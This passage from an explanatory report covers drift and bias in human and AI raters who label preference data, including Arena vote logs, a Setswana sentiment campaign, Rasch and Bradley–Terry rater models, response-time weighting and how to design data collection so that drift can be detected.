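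The effect can also run in reverse. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk about Arena's data, includes votes cast after Chen and colleagues' log ended. Among votes on the 25 strongest models, the share marked "both are bad" fell from 17–20% to about 12% after the arrival of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and later to about 9%. If that share fell by 8 percentage points and all of those votes became decisive, the lead in the example would grow from 75 to 85 points.

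These later figures don't show whether raters' standards stopped rising, because the 25 strongest models kept changing. The standards could have levelled off, or the models could have improved faster than standards rose. Gostev thinks that users' expectations and prompts have continued to change. Someone would have to repeat the comparison within unchanged pairs to find out how much harsher raters have become since August 2024.

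### Three raters and seven batches of tweets

The Setswana campaign described in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* was much smaller, but its log records who assigned each label and when. Three students who were native speakers sorted 3,565 tweets by sentiment. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 on their own schedules, without seeing each other's labels.

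The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 0 if people agree as often as they would by labeling at random and 1 if they always agree. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Assuming the calculation used all five labels, these values mean that two raters agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. The steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Kappa for the whole campaign was 0.76, which is excellent by the usual guidelines, so the overall figure alone would not reveal the decline.

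Rushing doesn't seem to explain the drop in agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement dropped most after the raters' speed had levelled off. Raters were also no faster on the tweets they disagreed about than on those they agreed about.

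Agreement was much more closely related to how far apart in time the three raters had labelled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. They also point to the university calendar. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the seventh stretched over a month as the end of term approached. On average, the raters labelled the same tweet less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart in the last.

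A delay can't cause disagreement by itself, because a rater with a settled standard would give the same label on any day. Something else must have changed, such as the raters' attention or their idea of what "neutral" meant. Students with exams coming up might well have lost interest in labeling tweets. If so, the exams would have caused both the delays and the poorer labels, and getting everyone to work in the same week would help only if they also had time to concentrate.

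The agreement of 0.98 may instead mean that the three raters conferred. To label hundreds of tweets within a minute of each other, they had to start together and keep almost the same pace, so they may have been sitting in the same room. The software hid their labels from each other, but they could still have talked. Agreement of 0.98 is remarkably high for a task where the line between "negative" and "neutral" was often unclear. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, people who labelled hate speech agreed with their own earlier labels only about three-quarters of the time. It also seems unlikely that standards drifted enough to reduce agreement from 0.98 to 0.80 within an hour and then stayed the same for the rest of the day. Shared working sessions fit this sudden drop better, although the second group has only 120 tweets and there is no direct evidence that the raters conferred.

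If the raters did work side by side at first, the early batches may have looked better than they were. Agreement would have been about 0.98 in a batch labelled entirely in joint sessions and about 0.65 in one labelled entirely on separate days. A switch from joint to separate work could then explain most of the fall to 0.60 without any fatigue.

The short gaps come mostly from the early batches, and the researchers did not separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the batch. Comparing short and long gaps within a single batch would be a simple check. If tweets labelled minutes apart still had much higher agreement, timing or joint work would be the better explanation. If the difference disappeared, the cause would more likely be something that changed between batches.

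Runs of identical labels are the best evidence that attention declined. In the last two batches, the average run was 1.7 to 1.9 labels long, compared with about 1.6 for an attentive rater who would have seen the whole dataset's mix of labels in random order. Two raters produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement was falling most. But runs also depend on the mix of tweets in each batch, so a better test would compare each label with the right answer as well as with the previous label.

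### How one label affects the next

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, carried out such a test on several public datasets. They predicted each label from the rater's previous label and from an expert's label for the current item:

$$\text{label}_t = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{label}_{t-1} + b_2 \times \text{expert label}_t + \text{error}$$

If raters judge each item on its own, b₁ should be zero. A positive value means a rater tends to repeat the previous label more often than the items justify, and a negative value means the rater tends to switch. Statisticians call this link between successive labels autocorrelation.

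In one task, online workers decided which of two events in a text had happened first. For workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, b₁ was −0.57 logits. With that value, a worker who had a 50% chance of giving a particular answer after the opposite one would have only a 36% chance of repeating it. In another task, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, b₁ was −0.17. Raters may expect the answers to alternate, like gamblers who think that red is due after a run of black. A rater comparing AI answers could similarly feel that the one on the right is due to be better. If the sides are random, this would not favour any model, but it would make individual labels less reliable.

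Scores for translations showed a weaker pattern in the opposite direction. Mathur and colleagues used the average of at least 15 raters in place of an expert's score. Among good raters, a score one standard deviation higher was followed by a score 0.03 standard deviations higher. For raters whose work failed the quality checks, the figure was 0.19. This resembles the Arena result, in which voters gave slightly milder verdicts after strong models. Both results differ from those for student teachers, who gave harsher marks after a run of good essays.

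The effect also weakened as good raters worked through their 100 translations, from 0.044 in the first third to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. These raters were probably still learning to use the scale at the start, since fatigue might be expected to make them lean more on the previous score. The raters who failed the quality checks showed no such improvement.

Averaging did not remove the effect, because all the raters saw the translations in the same order. With one rater per translation, those that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a poor one. With 15 raters, the difference was still 0.12. Part of this may be chance, since a coefficient of 0.03 would account for only about 0.07, and in a fixed order, better translations may have happened to follow good ones. The tweet experiment by Beck and colleagues had the same weakness.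 Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each rater a separate random order, so that order effects differ between raters and largely cancel out.

### Fatigue and time in the three sets of logs

In all three sets of logs, the label depended partly on when the rater gave it, but an overall average did not show this. The share of "both are bad" votes on Arena looked flat, the Setswana campaign passed the usual agreement test, and the average translation scores did not reveal the effect of the previous item.

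The logs provide much less support for fatigue. On Arena, people were harsher from their first vote. The Setswana raters may have lost interest, but their schedules and possible joint sessions explain the figures at least as well. In the translation task, the previous item influenced good raters less as they continued. These results don't contradict the experiment on long scoring shifts, where shorter sessions improved accuracy, because the logs mostly cover short visits or work that people could spread over days.

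Only the Arena votes here also include choices between AI answers, and those choices were steadier than the judgments of whether the answers were good enough. A log of paid raters comparing AI answers over full working days would be a much better test of fatigue.

Votes can change over a session for reasons other than rater fatigue. The interface LMArena launched in May 2025 lets people continue a conversation after they vote, and the company has released data that include each vote's position in the session. Google's Gemini models won less often in later votes than in first votes, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often. The task changed between votes, so fatigue is only one possible explanation. After each vote, the site gives two new models the conversation with the winning answer included, so a Gemini model often had to continue from another company's answer. When the previous winner was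 also a Gemini model, the decline from the first vote to the second was much smaller.

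## Rater models fitted to AI feedback data

Logs can show that labels have changed, but correcting them requires a statistical model of the raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied the many-facet Rasch model, which examination boards use, to AI systems that label text. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people labelled 50,070 social media comments, and had nine language models label some of the same comments.

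Each rater answered ten questions about a comment, ranging from whether its tone was negative to whether it called for genocide. The Rasch model combines the answers into one hatefulness score for each comment and estimates each rater's severity. A severe rater here is one who gives lower scores, and so is less likely to call a comment hateful.

### Nine language models on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human raters, then placed each language model on that scale. All nine models were less severe than the median human rater. GPT-5.4 was fairly close to the median, at −0.18 logits, while Llama 3.3 70B was below −1. When a rater with a severity of zero has a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, GPT-5.4 would choose it 54% of the time and Llama more than 75%.

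The researchers also reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and tone last. Most models became more severe, meaning less likely to choose the more hateful answer, but the change was significant only for the four that scored lowest on a general index of capability. Those four models' odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. With a factor of 1.84, a 50% chance would become 35%. People can be about as sensitive to question order as some of these models. In the earlier experiment summarised by Kern and colleagues, asking about hate speech second instead of first reduced the odds of that label by a factor of about 1.35.

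A single severity for each model hid differences between questions. All nine models answered yes to the general hate speech question more readily than their overall severity predicted, but mostly less readily to the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of people and models called it violent, but 75% of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11% of models. Severity also depended on the target. Every model rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than its overall severity predicted. That difference would not cancel out in a choice between two answers if only one of them mentioned Muslims.

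The Rasch thresholds also show whether raters use the answer options as intended. If a question offers "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", and the thresholds are −1 and +1 logits, a rater has a 58% probability of choosing "neutral" for a middling comment. If the thresholds are in the wrong order, +1 and −1, that probability is only 16%, and "neutral" is not the most likely answer for any comment, so the option adds little information.

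The language models' thresholds on the violence question had no sensible order, yet their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758. Alpha measures agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 when raters always agree. The models could agree this well if they all jumped from one end of the scale to the other on the same comments. The alpha comes from a reference set of 70 comments and the thresholds from a set of 5,990, so the two don't describe exactly the same labels. Human raters had similar trouble with this question, and the corpus's creators merged its five options into two.

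### What the human corpus shows about correcting severity

In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built the corpus so that they could estimate severity even though each person labelled only 26 comments. Six of the 26 came from the reference set, and each of the other 20 went to four raters. These overlaps linked all the raters in one network.

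The severity estimates had a reliability of 0.94, meaning that about 94% of their variation came from real differences between raters and the rest from measurement error. This is good evidence that a large project can measure severity even when its workers are anonymous and take part only briefly. Correcting for severity should matter most for comments with few raters, since averaging four raters' scores reduces the typical error from severity by only about half compared with a single rater.

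Kennedy and colleagues don't compare corrected scores with simple averages, so it is less clear how much the correction improved the scores. They show that the share of raters who called a comment hate speech explained only 36% of the variation in the corrected scores, but those scores also draw on nine other questions. They also trained language models on the results. One predicted the corrected score directly, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.839 with the actual scores. Another received each rater's severity as an input and predicted the ten answers separately, with a correlation of 0.843. Both learned from corrected data, so comparing them doesn't measure the value of the correction either.

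The corpus and model can't be used to measure drift, because each rater took part only once, for a median of 49 minutes, and the model gives each person a single severity. The verdicts are also absolute rather than comparative. When raters must choose between two answers, severity should already cancel out, so a developer using such comparisons needs to model other rater effects.

### Adding rater effects to the Bradley–Terry model

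The plain Bradley–Terry model treats all raters as interchangeable and ignores where each answer appeared. The table shows four extensions.

| Added term | What it corrects | Data it needs | When the data cannot determine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A lean towards one side | The side on which each answer appeared, and rater identities to estimate individual leans | Each model always appears on the same side. |
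| Tie threshold | Differences in how small a gap raters call a tie | Ties recorded separately from "both are bad", and rater identities | A rater calls every pair a tie. |
| Consistency for each rater | Unequal reliability | Rater identities, and pairs that link the raters | A rater's pairs have nothing in common with anyone else's. |
| Consistency or position that changes over time | Fatigue, learning and growing habits | Rater identities, timestamps and comparable pairs at different times | Harder pairs always come later, or a model changes sides as the session goes on. |

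A position term adds a rater's lean towards one side, ℓ, to the difference in quality. If a developer always shows the new model on the left, a lean towards the left and a better new model produce identical data, however many labels there are. Randomizing the sides solves this problem, but estimating one rater's lean still requires many labels. With 400 choices between closely matched answers, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.1 logits, so a lean of 0.2 would be barely detectable.

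*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) cites Rao and Kupper's 1967 tie model. The model has the same form as the tie formula given earlier, with a threshold t on each side of zero. Giving each rater a separate t would let an analyst recover the same quality gap from a cautious rater and a decisive one. If a rater calls every pair a tie, the analyst learns only that the rater's threshold is wide.

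### Two ways to model an inconsistent rater

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced a model known as Crowd-BT, which gives each rater a reliability η between 0 and 1:

$$P(A) = \eta\,\sigma(g) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(-g)$$

Here g is the quality gap in favour of A. A rater with η = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 reverses every choice. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares this model with another that multiplies the gap by the rater's consistency c, giving P(A) = σ(cg).

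The two models imply different kinds of error. With a gap of 1 logit, a rater with η = 0.75 and a rater with c = 0.5 both choose the better answer about 62% of the time. With a gap of 4 logits, the first does so 74% of the time and the second 88%. Crowd-BT therefore suits a rater who sometimes clicks the wrong side however obvious the choice, while the second model suits one who struggles to see small differences but notices large ones. When the answers are closely matched, a label from either rater carries about a quarter of the information in a label from a fully consistent rater.

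Both models need a further assumption to fix their scale. In the second, doubling every rater's consistency and halving every quality gap leaves all the predictions unchanged, so analysts fix either one rater's consistency or the average across raters. In Crowd-BT, replacing every η with 1 − η and reversing the quality ranking of the answers also leaves the predictions unchanged, so the analyst has to assume that most raters prefer the better answer.

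A rater model can be fitted even if only one person judges each pair. The argument-quality dataset contains 13,952 comparisons of 1,271 arguments, with one crowd worker per pair. Agreement on a pair can't be calculated, but each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, so workers can be compared through the arguments they have in common. This is harder with AI training data if each answer appears in only one pair. Raters then have to be compared through a reward model that predicts quality from the text, and the reward model's errors can look like rater inconsistency.

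Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out that Crowd-BT can treat a biased rater as a random one and lose the useful information in that person's labels. In their model, factorBT, a rater sometimes judges quality and sometimes responds to an irrelevant feature, such as which side of the screen an item appears on.

Suppose a rater reads 60% of pairs and clicks left on the rest. If this rater chooses the right-hand answer, they must have read the pair. If the two answers differ in quality by 1 logit, the rater is 2.7 times as likely to choose the right-hand answer when it is better as when it is worse, the same ratio as for a rater who reads every pair. Choosing the left-hand answer is weaker evidence because the ratio is only 1.5. An analyst using factorBT can distinguish these labels, while Crowd-BT gives both the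 same reduced weight.

Bugakova and colleagues say that some raters are biased only when confused or tired, and give this as a reason to keep the rest of their labels. But their model, factorBT, gives each rater one fixed probability of judging by quality, so it can't represent a rater who reads carefully in the morning but defaults to the left-hand option in the afternoon.

### Consistency that changes during a shift

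A simple extension would let consistency fall with the number of hours worked, h:

$$c(h) = c_0\, e^{-\delta h}$$

If δ is 0.05, consistency falls by about 5% an hour and is 26% lower after six hours. A similar term could let a rater's bias towards one side grow over time. An analyst could also estimate a separate value for each period or link the values across periods, as in models of how examiners' severity changes.

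As with repeated pairs, a fall in consistency looks the same as a run of pairs whose answers are closer in quality, so the pairs have to come in random order. Even with random order, estimating each rater's decline takes much more data than estimating the average. For pairs with a known gap of 1 logit, a 25% fall in consistency lowers how often raters choose the better answer from 73% to 68%. An analyst would need about 1,200 independent choices from the start of shifts and as many from the end to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. A large project could collect these in a day, but a single rater might need weeks, during which their standards could change for other reasons.

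Crowd-BT, factorBT and the model by Liu and colleagues all leave out time and rater state. They can reduce the influence of a rater who is usually unreliable, but they don't account for changes in that rater's reliability from hour to hour.

### How much the extra terms improve predictions

The usual test is to fit a model to some labels and compute its held-out log loss on others. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each label, the same penalty used in reward-model training, and lower is better.

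Liu and colleagues tested their model on four datasets of choices by AI judges. Adding a position term to a Bradley–Terry model that already gave each judge its own consistency reduced the log loss by 14–23%. In the dataset with the largest gain, the log loss fell from 0.623 to 0.482, so the typical probability the model gave to the judge's choice rose from 54% to 62%.

Other additions helped less. Letting consistency vary by judge reduced the log loss by 1–3% in a model that already included position, answer length and model family. Modeling ties explicitly, instead of counting each as half a win, reduced it by 0.1–1.8% in a version where all judges had the same consistency.

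The improvement also shrank when Liu and colleagues used the scores learned from AI judges to predict 1,689 human votes. Adding the position term reduced the log loss from 0.569 to 0.560, or about 1.5%. It also swapped the top two of six models, which made the ranking match the human one. So only part of the improvement in predicting a biased judge's choices reflects a better measure of quality.

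A position term should improve the fit only slightly for human raters. If everyone leans toward the same position by 0.2 logits and all pairs are evenly matched, the term can reduce log loss by only about 0.7%. The gain could be larger if individuals lean strongly in opposite directions. Bugakova and colleagues report that factorBT ranked items more accurately than earlier models on real crowdsourced data, so modelling individual biases can help with people too.

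Leaving out a bias can also make an analyst too confident. In simulations with several biases, Liu and colleagues found that the 95% confidence intervals from a model without bias terms contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 labels and 36% with 10,000. More labels made the intervals narrower without moving them closer to the true value. Intervals from the full model, which included the bias terms, contained the true value about 95% of the time, but only when the researchers allowed for similarity between judgements of the same prompt.

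### Reward models for individual raters

A rater-specific reward model can weight the features of an answer differently for each rater. One rater might put twice the usual weight on brevity, while another cares mostly about warmth. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe two obstacles to this approach. Large datasets are often anonymous or contain too few choices from each person, and a developer who knew everyone's preferences perfectly would still have to decide how to combine them.

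*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) presents a mental healthcare dataset labelled by clinicians. It adds rater-specific parameters to a Bradley–Terry model to reduce overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the data as if they were real. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) accounts for differences in rater quality when combining choices into a ranking.

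A correction that produces better rankings may not produce a better language model when the model is trained on the corrected preferences. Luo and colleagues' correction did improve trained models, but it gave less weight to individual labels and didn't require rater identities.

### What response times add

Echenique and colleagues use the time a rater takes to choose as a clue to the strength of the preference. They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a limit of b in favour of one answer or −b in favour of the other. The evidence moves towards the preferred answer at an average speed of v, called the drift. The model predicts both the choice and the average decision time:

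$$P(A) = \sigma(2bv) \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

If b is 1, a rater with a mild preference (v = 0.5) chooses the preferred answer 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units of time on average. A rater with a strong preference (v = 2) chooses it 98% of the time and takes 0.48 units. Keswani and colleagues found that slower choices between kidney patients were slightly less stable, which fits this pattern.

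Taking response times into account can change which answer appears to have more support. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer answer A (v = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer B (v = −2). Raters choose A in 52% of comparisons, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model puts A slightly ahead. But the average strength of preference is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, which favours B.

The method by Echenique and colleagues turns each response time into a weight, gives it a plus or minus sign depending on the choice, and averages the results. They prove that, under the model's assumptions, this estimate approaches the true average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. The method outperformed one based on choices alone in simulations and in data on people choosing between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones. These tests did not involve AI answers, and the researchers note that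 standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes all raters need the same amount of evidence before choosing. A tired rater who needs only half the usual amount would choose the preferred answer 62% of the time instead of 73% and take about a quarter as long. An analyst who assumes the usual amount would mistake haste for a strong preference. The method also estimates this shared amount mainly from the fastest answers, so some careless clicking could distort the estimate for all raters. Reading two long answers may take minutes, which could hide a difference of a few seconds in decision time. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for raters who need different amounts of evidence and for time spent on other processing.

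The same model might still help distinguish kinds of fatigue. If a tired rater takes in evidence half as quickly but still waits for the usual amount before choosing, they also pick the preferred answer 62% of the time, and their response time rises only slightly, from 0.92 to about 0.98 units. The hasty rater is just as inconsistent but takes 0.24 units, about a quarter as long. To use response times this way, a developer would have to account for differences in reading speed and answer length.

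### Could these models silence a minority?

Disagreement between raters can look like unreliability in a model that assumes they all share one order of quality. Suppose all raters are equally consistent, but 80% prefer a warm answer to a blunt one by 1 logit and 20% prefer the blunt one by 1 logit. Raters then choose the warm answer 64% of the time, and a plain Bradley–Terry model estimates the warm answer's lead at 0.57 logits, close to the true average preference of 0.6.

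Given many such pairs, Crowd-BT fits these data perfectly with a lead of 1 logit, a reliability of 1 for the majority and a reliability of 0 for the minority. It then reverses the minority's votes, counting each vote for the blunt answer as evidence for the warm one. If the same people agree with the majority on facts, their estimated reliability may be close to 0.5, and their votes on both tone and facts will have almost no effect. A model with a consistency multiplier that can't be negative would also give their votes little or no weight.

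A rater model can estimate taste and consistency separately. If it includes a term for how much each person likes warmth, it can describe a minority rater as having normal consistency and an unusual taste. The data can support this interpretation if the rater reliably chooses blunt answers but agrees with others when both answers are equally warm. Liu and colleagues' results on answer position show that such terms are useful, since some AI judges with low estimated consistency turned out to strongly favor one position.

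This solution works only for features that the analyst includes. If minority raters care about religious language and the model has terms only for warmth and length, their choices will still look erratic. The solution also requires enough labels from each person, because models with many raters often pull uncertain estimates towards the group's average. In the example above, a minority rater's true preference is −1 logit. A standard method of this kind would estimate it at about −0.3 on average with ten labels on such pairs, and at about −0.9 with 100. Raters who contribute few labels would therefore appear more conventional than they are.

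High consistency doesn't prove that a rater's preference should count. A rater who always chooses the longer answer to save time is perfectly consistent. If strain makes a rater prefer comforting answers for a month, a model without a time term would treat that as a lasting preference.

Even if a rater model correctly separates taste from consistency, developers still have to decide how much influence a minority should have. Averaging the strength of preferences can let a minority with strong views outweigh a majority with mild ones, as in the response-time example, while counting choices favours the majority. A developer could train a model to give different answers to different users, which would avoid some of these conflicts, but not those over a single safety rule that applies to everyone.

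### When the data do not fit the model

In the Rasch tradition, analysts treat a poor fit as a finding about the questions, the raters or the idea they are trying to measure. They may rewrite a question, merge answer options or exclude a rater. Machine-learning researchers more often add parameters until the model predicts the labels well.

Kennedy and colleagues avoided models in which some questions respond more strongly to hatefulness than others, because the questions' order of difficulty could then depend on the comment. The same problem can arise when raters who give scores differ in consistency. Suppose two raters both have a severity of zero, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.5. For work 2 logits above a threshold, the first gives the higher score 88% of the time and the second 73%. For work 2 logits below it, the first does so 12% of the time and the second 27%.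 The second rater is stricter with good work and more lenient with poor work, so which rater is more severe depends on the quality of the work.

This objection is weaker for choices between two answers. Differences in raters' consistency don't change how the answers rank, as long as every rater's consistency is positive, but differences in taste can.

The Rasch approach can also discard minority views. Kennedy and colleagues excluded 24% of raters because their fit statistics were too high or too low, or because they rarely identified a target group in the comments. Further checks, such as completion time, location and extreme severity, brought the total to 31.6%. Many of these raters were probably careless, but someone with a coherent but unusual idea of hatefulness could also fit the model badly. Removing inconsistent raters can change majority verdicts, as the PluriHarms data suggest.

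Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, regard severity as part of a rater's perspective and argue that disagreement contains useful information. They cite evidence that people are more likely to see hatefulness in comments about their own groups. A model with one severity per person can't represent that pattern, so an analyst who excludes raters for poor fit may remove some of the perspectives the corpus was meant to preserve. The 0.94 reliability describes only the raters who remained after the exclusions, and would probably have been lower with everyone included.

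Adding parameters avoids discarding these raters, but it can hide a problem that the developer should fix. If many raters choose the left-hand answer because the right-hand one is partly off the screen, a position term will improve the model's predictions, but the raters will still miss part of the text.

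## Designing large-scale collection so that drift can be seen

A rater model can use only the information that the developer saved with each label. If the developer didn't record who gave a label or when, no later analysis can recover that information. Before collection begins, the developer also has to plan the checks that expose drift.

### What each record needs

Besides the prompt, the answers and the choice, a preference record needs six facts about how the label came about.

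| Field | What an analyst can't tell apart without it |
|---|---|
| Stable rater identifier | One rater changing, and a different rater taking over |
| Time of the judgement | A gradual change, and a sudden one |
| Place in the session | Tiredness late in a shift, and a change over several weeks |
| Side on which each answer appeared | A better model, and a lean towards its side |
| Version of the instructions and screen | A new standard in raters' minds, and a new rule from the developer |
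| Batch | Changed raters, and a changed mix of prompts or models |

The identifier has to last. A vendor that gives the same people new codes every month makes each returning rater look like a newcomer.

Chatbot Arena shows why it matters to record the version of the web page. According to Chen and colleagues, the public log starts on 24 April 2023, but the site added its "both are bad" button on 29 April. Someone who didn't know this would see what looked like a sudden jump in rater severity. The log doesn't record the version, so the researchers had to find the dates of changes to the page in another source.

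Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that some missing facts can be approximated. Timestamps show how long a session lasted and where the gaps were, and the share of sensitive prompts among a rater's recent items roughly measures exposure to distressing material. Neither method works well without a rater identifier.

### What public datasets release

OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) came with 64,832 comparisons of summaries, each with a worker code and a batch name. LMSYS (2023), which ran Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations with anonymised user identifiers and timestamps. LMArena (2025) later released 140,000 more, which include each vote's place in a session. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents Meta's Community Alignment data, both include a code for each rater. *OpenAssistant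 Conversations* (2023) merges several raters' rankings into one. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents Arena Webdev Preferences, which contains 6,858 comparisons between websites built by AI agents.

| Dataset | Rater identifier | Time, batch or order | Other useful fields | Main limit for studying drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Yes | Batch | Rater's confidence | Later batches mainly served evaluation. |
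| Arena conversations, 2023 | Yes, anonymised | Timestamp | Both models, full text | It covers only April to June 2023. |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | Lost when rankings merge | Lost when rankings merge | Rank of each answer | Individual judgements are not visible in the ranks. |
| PRISM, 2024 | Yes, pseudonymised | Turn within a conversation | Score from 1 to 100 | Each person had few conversations. |
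| Arena vote log, August 2024 | Yes, from network address | Timestamp | Model on each side, prompt tags | It has no prompt or answer text. |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | Yes | Collection wave | Language | Half the raters had 26 conversations or fewer. |
| Arena 140K, 2025 | Session only | Place in session | Model on each side, full text | The list of key fields has no voter identifier or timestamp. |
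| Arena Webdev, 2026 | None listed | None listed | Both websites and the agents' working steps | Filters removed ties and very short or long visits. |

The August 2024 vote log is the most useful of these for studying drift, because an analyst can follow the same identifier over time and work out the order of its votes. Arena 140K is better for studying changes within a session, but its session identifiers don't let an analyst recognise someone who returns the next day. About 70% of its votes are the first in their session, although one session reached 118 votes.

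Filters can remove the evidence of drift. The Webdev researchers kept only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes with the websites. This is a sensible way to exclude careless votes, but if tired visitors vote faster, it also removes many of their votes and makes voting look steadier than it was. Flagging the excluded votes instead of deleting them would preserve the evidence.

Sampling can also make drift harder to detect. *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref, in which 227 raters supplied four labels for each comparison. A random selection of comparisons could have left very few from each rater, so the researchers selected raters and kept their comparisons together. A random tenth of a dataset keeps a tenth of each rater's labels but only about a hundredth of the pairs of repeated judgements, because both judgements have to be selected.

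### What developers have disclosed about their checks

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives one of the fullest public accounts of a collection process. Sixteen raters chose between long research reports written by AI systems. Each rater first judged 20 practice pairs and had to agree with the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of them. The software randomised which side each report appeared on, and at least three people judged each pair. The researchers flagged judgements that took under three minutes and reviewed any batch with low agreement. Nobody could judge more than 30 pairs a day or work for more than four hours without a break.

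Test pairs with agreed answers made up 5% of every batch. A rater whose accuracy on them fell below 80% "across a sliding window of 50 items" had to stop and retrain. If those 50 items include ordinary pairs, only two or three are test pairs, so a single mistake triggers the rule. A rater who is right 90% of the time would make at least one mistake in 27% of windows with three test pairs.

If the window means 50 test pairs, the rule is more reliable, but a rater would have to judge about 1,000 pairs to fill it, which takes 33 days at the daily limit. Even then, someone whose accuracy had fallen to 75% would have a 26% chance of passing, and someone with a satisfactory 85% would have a 12% chance of failing.

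The test pairs also came from the calibration set, so raters had probably seen them before. Raters who remember the agreed answers can do well on these pairs while judging new ones less carefully. Randomising the side on which each response appears only stops a stable preference for left or right from favouring one system. It does not prevent the preference itself, contrary to the guidelines.

Other disclosures cover smaller parts of the problem. In 2020 OpenAI explained that it had trained one of its models on batches 3 to 10 and that later batches were mainly for evaluation, so a change after batch 10 could come from the new purpose rather than the raters. LMArena's 2025 notes describe a new interface and tagging model, which could also cause changes that don't come from the raters.

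In *The urban right to AI* (2026), eighteen people compared images of public spaces. The researchers found that asking about six criteria at once was more tiring and harder to use, so they showed three at a time. Few developers publish even this much, though they may run checks they don't describe.

### Connected designs

Suppose a morning team gives one set of chatbot answers an average score of 7 out of 10, and an evening team gives a different set an average of 5. The evening team may be two points harsher, its answers may be two points worse, or the gap may be a mixture of both. The scores fit all of these explanations equally well, and collecting thousands more in the same way wouldn't show which is right.

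Suppose both teams also score the same 50 answers, and their averages are 6.5 and 5.5. The evening team is about one point harsher, so severity explains roughly half of the original difference and quality explains the rest. The shared items make the design connected, so the analyst can place both teams on one scale.

A rater's severity cancels out in forced choices because it applies to both answers, but differences in consistency can still be confused with differences between the pairs. If the morning team picks the stronger model's answer in 75% of its pairs and the evening team does so in 65% of different pairs, the evening team may be 44% less consistent, or the quality gaps in its pairs may be 44% smaller. The analyst can tell which if both teams judge some of the same pairs.

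Answers also need to be linked by comparisons. If raters only compare A with B and C with D, adding ten points to the scores of both C and D changes none of the predictions for those pairs, so the data can't rank A against C. Comparing B with C would link the pairs, but the link would be very weak if it relied on a single label.

Most developers will also want to link periods by having raters judge some of the same pairs in each. If each week shares pairs only with the week before, errors accumulate. For example, if each link has an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, a comparison of weeks 1 and 17 has a standard error of 0.4 logits. Using the same set of pairs every week allows a direct comparison between any two weeks, but raters may start to remember the pairs. One compromise is to replace a quarter of the set each month, so that old and new pairs always overlap.

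Public voting rarely provides such links because, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes, prompts are almost never reused across pairs of models. The models still connect the votes, since each is compared with many others. This is enough to rank the models on average, and the Arena correction described earlier used unchanged models as references. But these connections can't show whether people would judge the same two answers differently a year later.

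### Matching the control to the distortion

Randomising which answer appears on the left shows whether a rater favours one position. Over enough labels, a rater with no such lean should choose the left-hand answer about half the time, so every ordinary label contributes to the check. In the study of Chinese paintings by Zhao and colleagues, one specialist chose painting A 70% of the time, which would have been clear evidence of a lean if the positions had been random.

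Developers can detect unstable judgements by showing a rater the same pair again without saying so, with the sides swapped half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeating every pair would cost too much, but argue that repeating a small subset can still be informative. They don't specify how small the subset can be. Repeats can't reveal a bias that affects both judgements equally.

Developers can detect a shift that raters share by having all of them, including newcomers, judge the same anchor pairs in every period. Some anchors should have a checkable answer, such as a pair in which one response contains an invented reference. Others should test taste, for example by pairing a warm reply to a bereaved user with a plain one. The taste pairs don't need a correct answer, because the developer only watches whether the share of raters choosing the warm reply changes. If raters can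 mark "both are bad", how often they do so on the anchors can also show whether their severity has changed.

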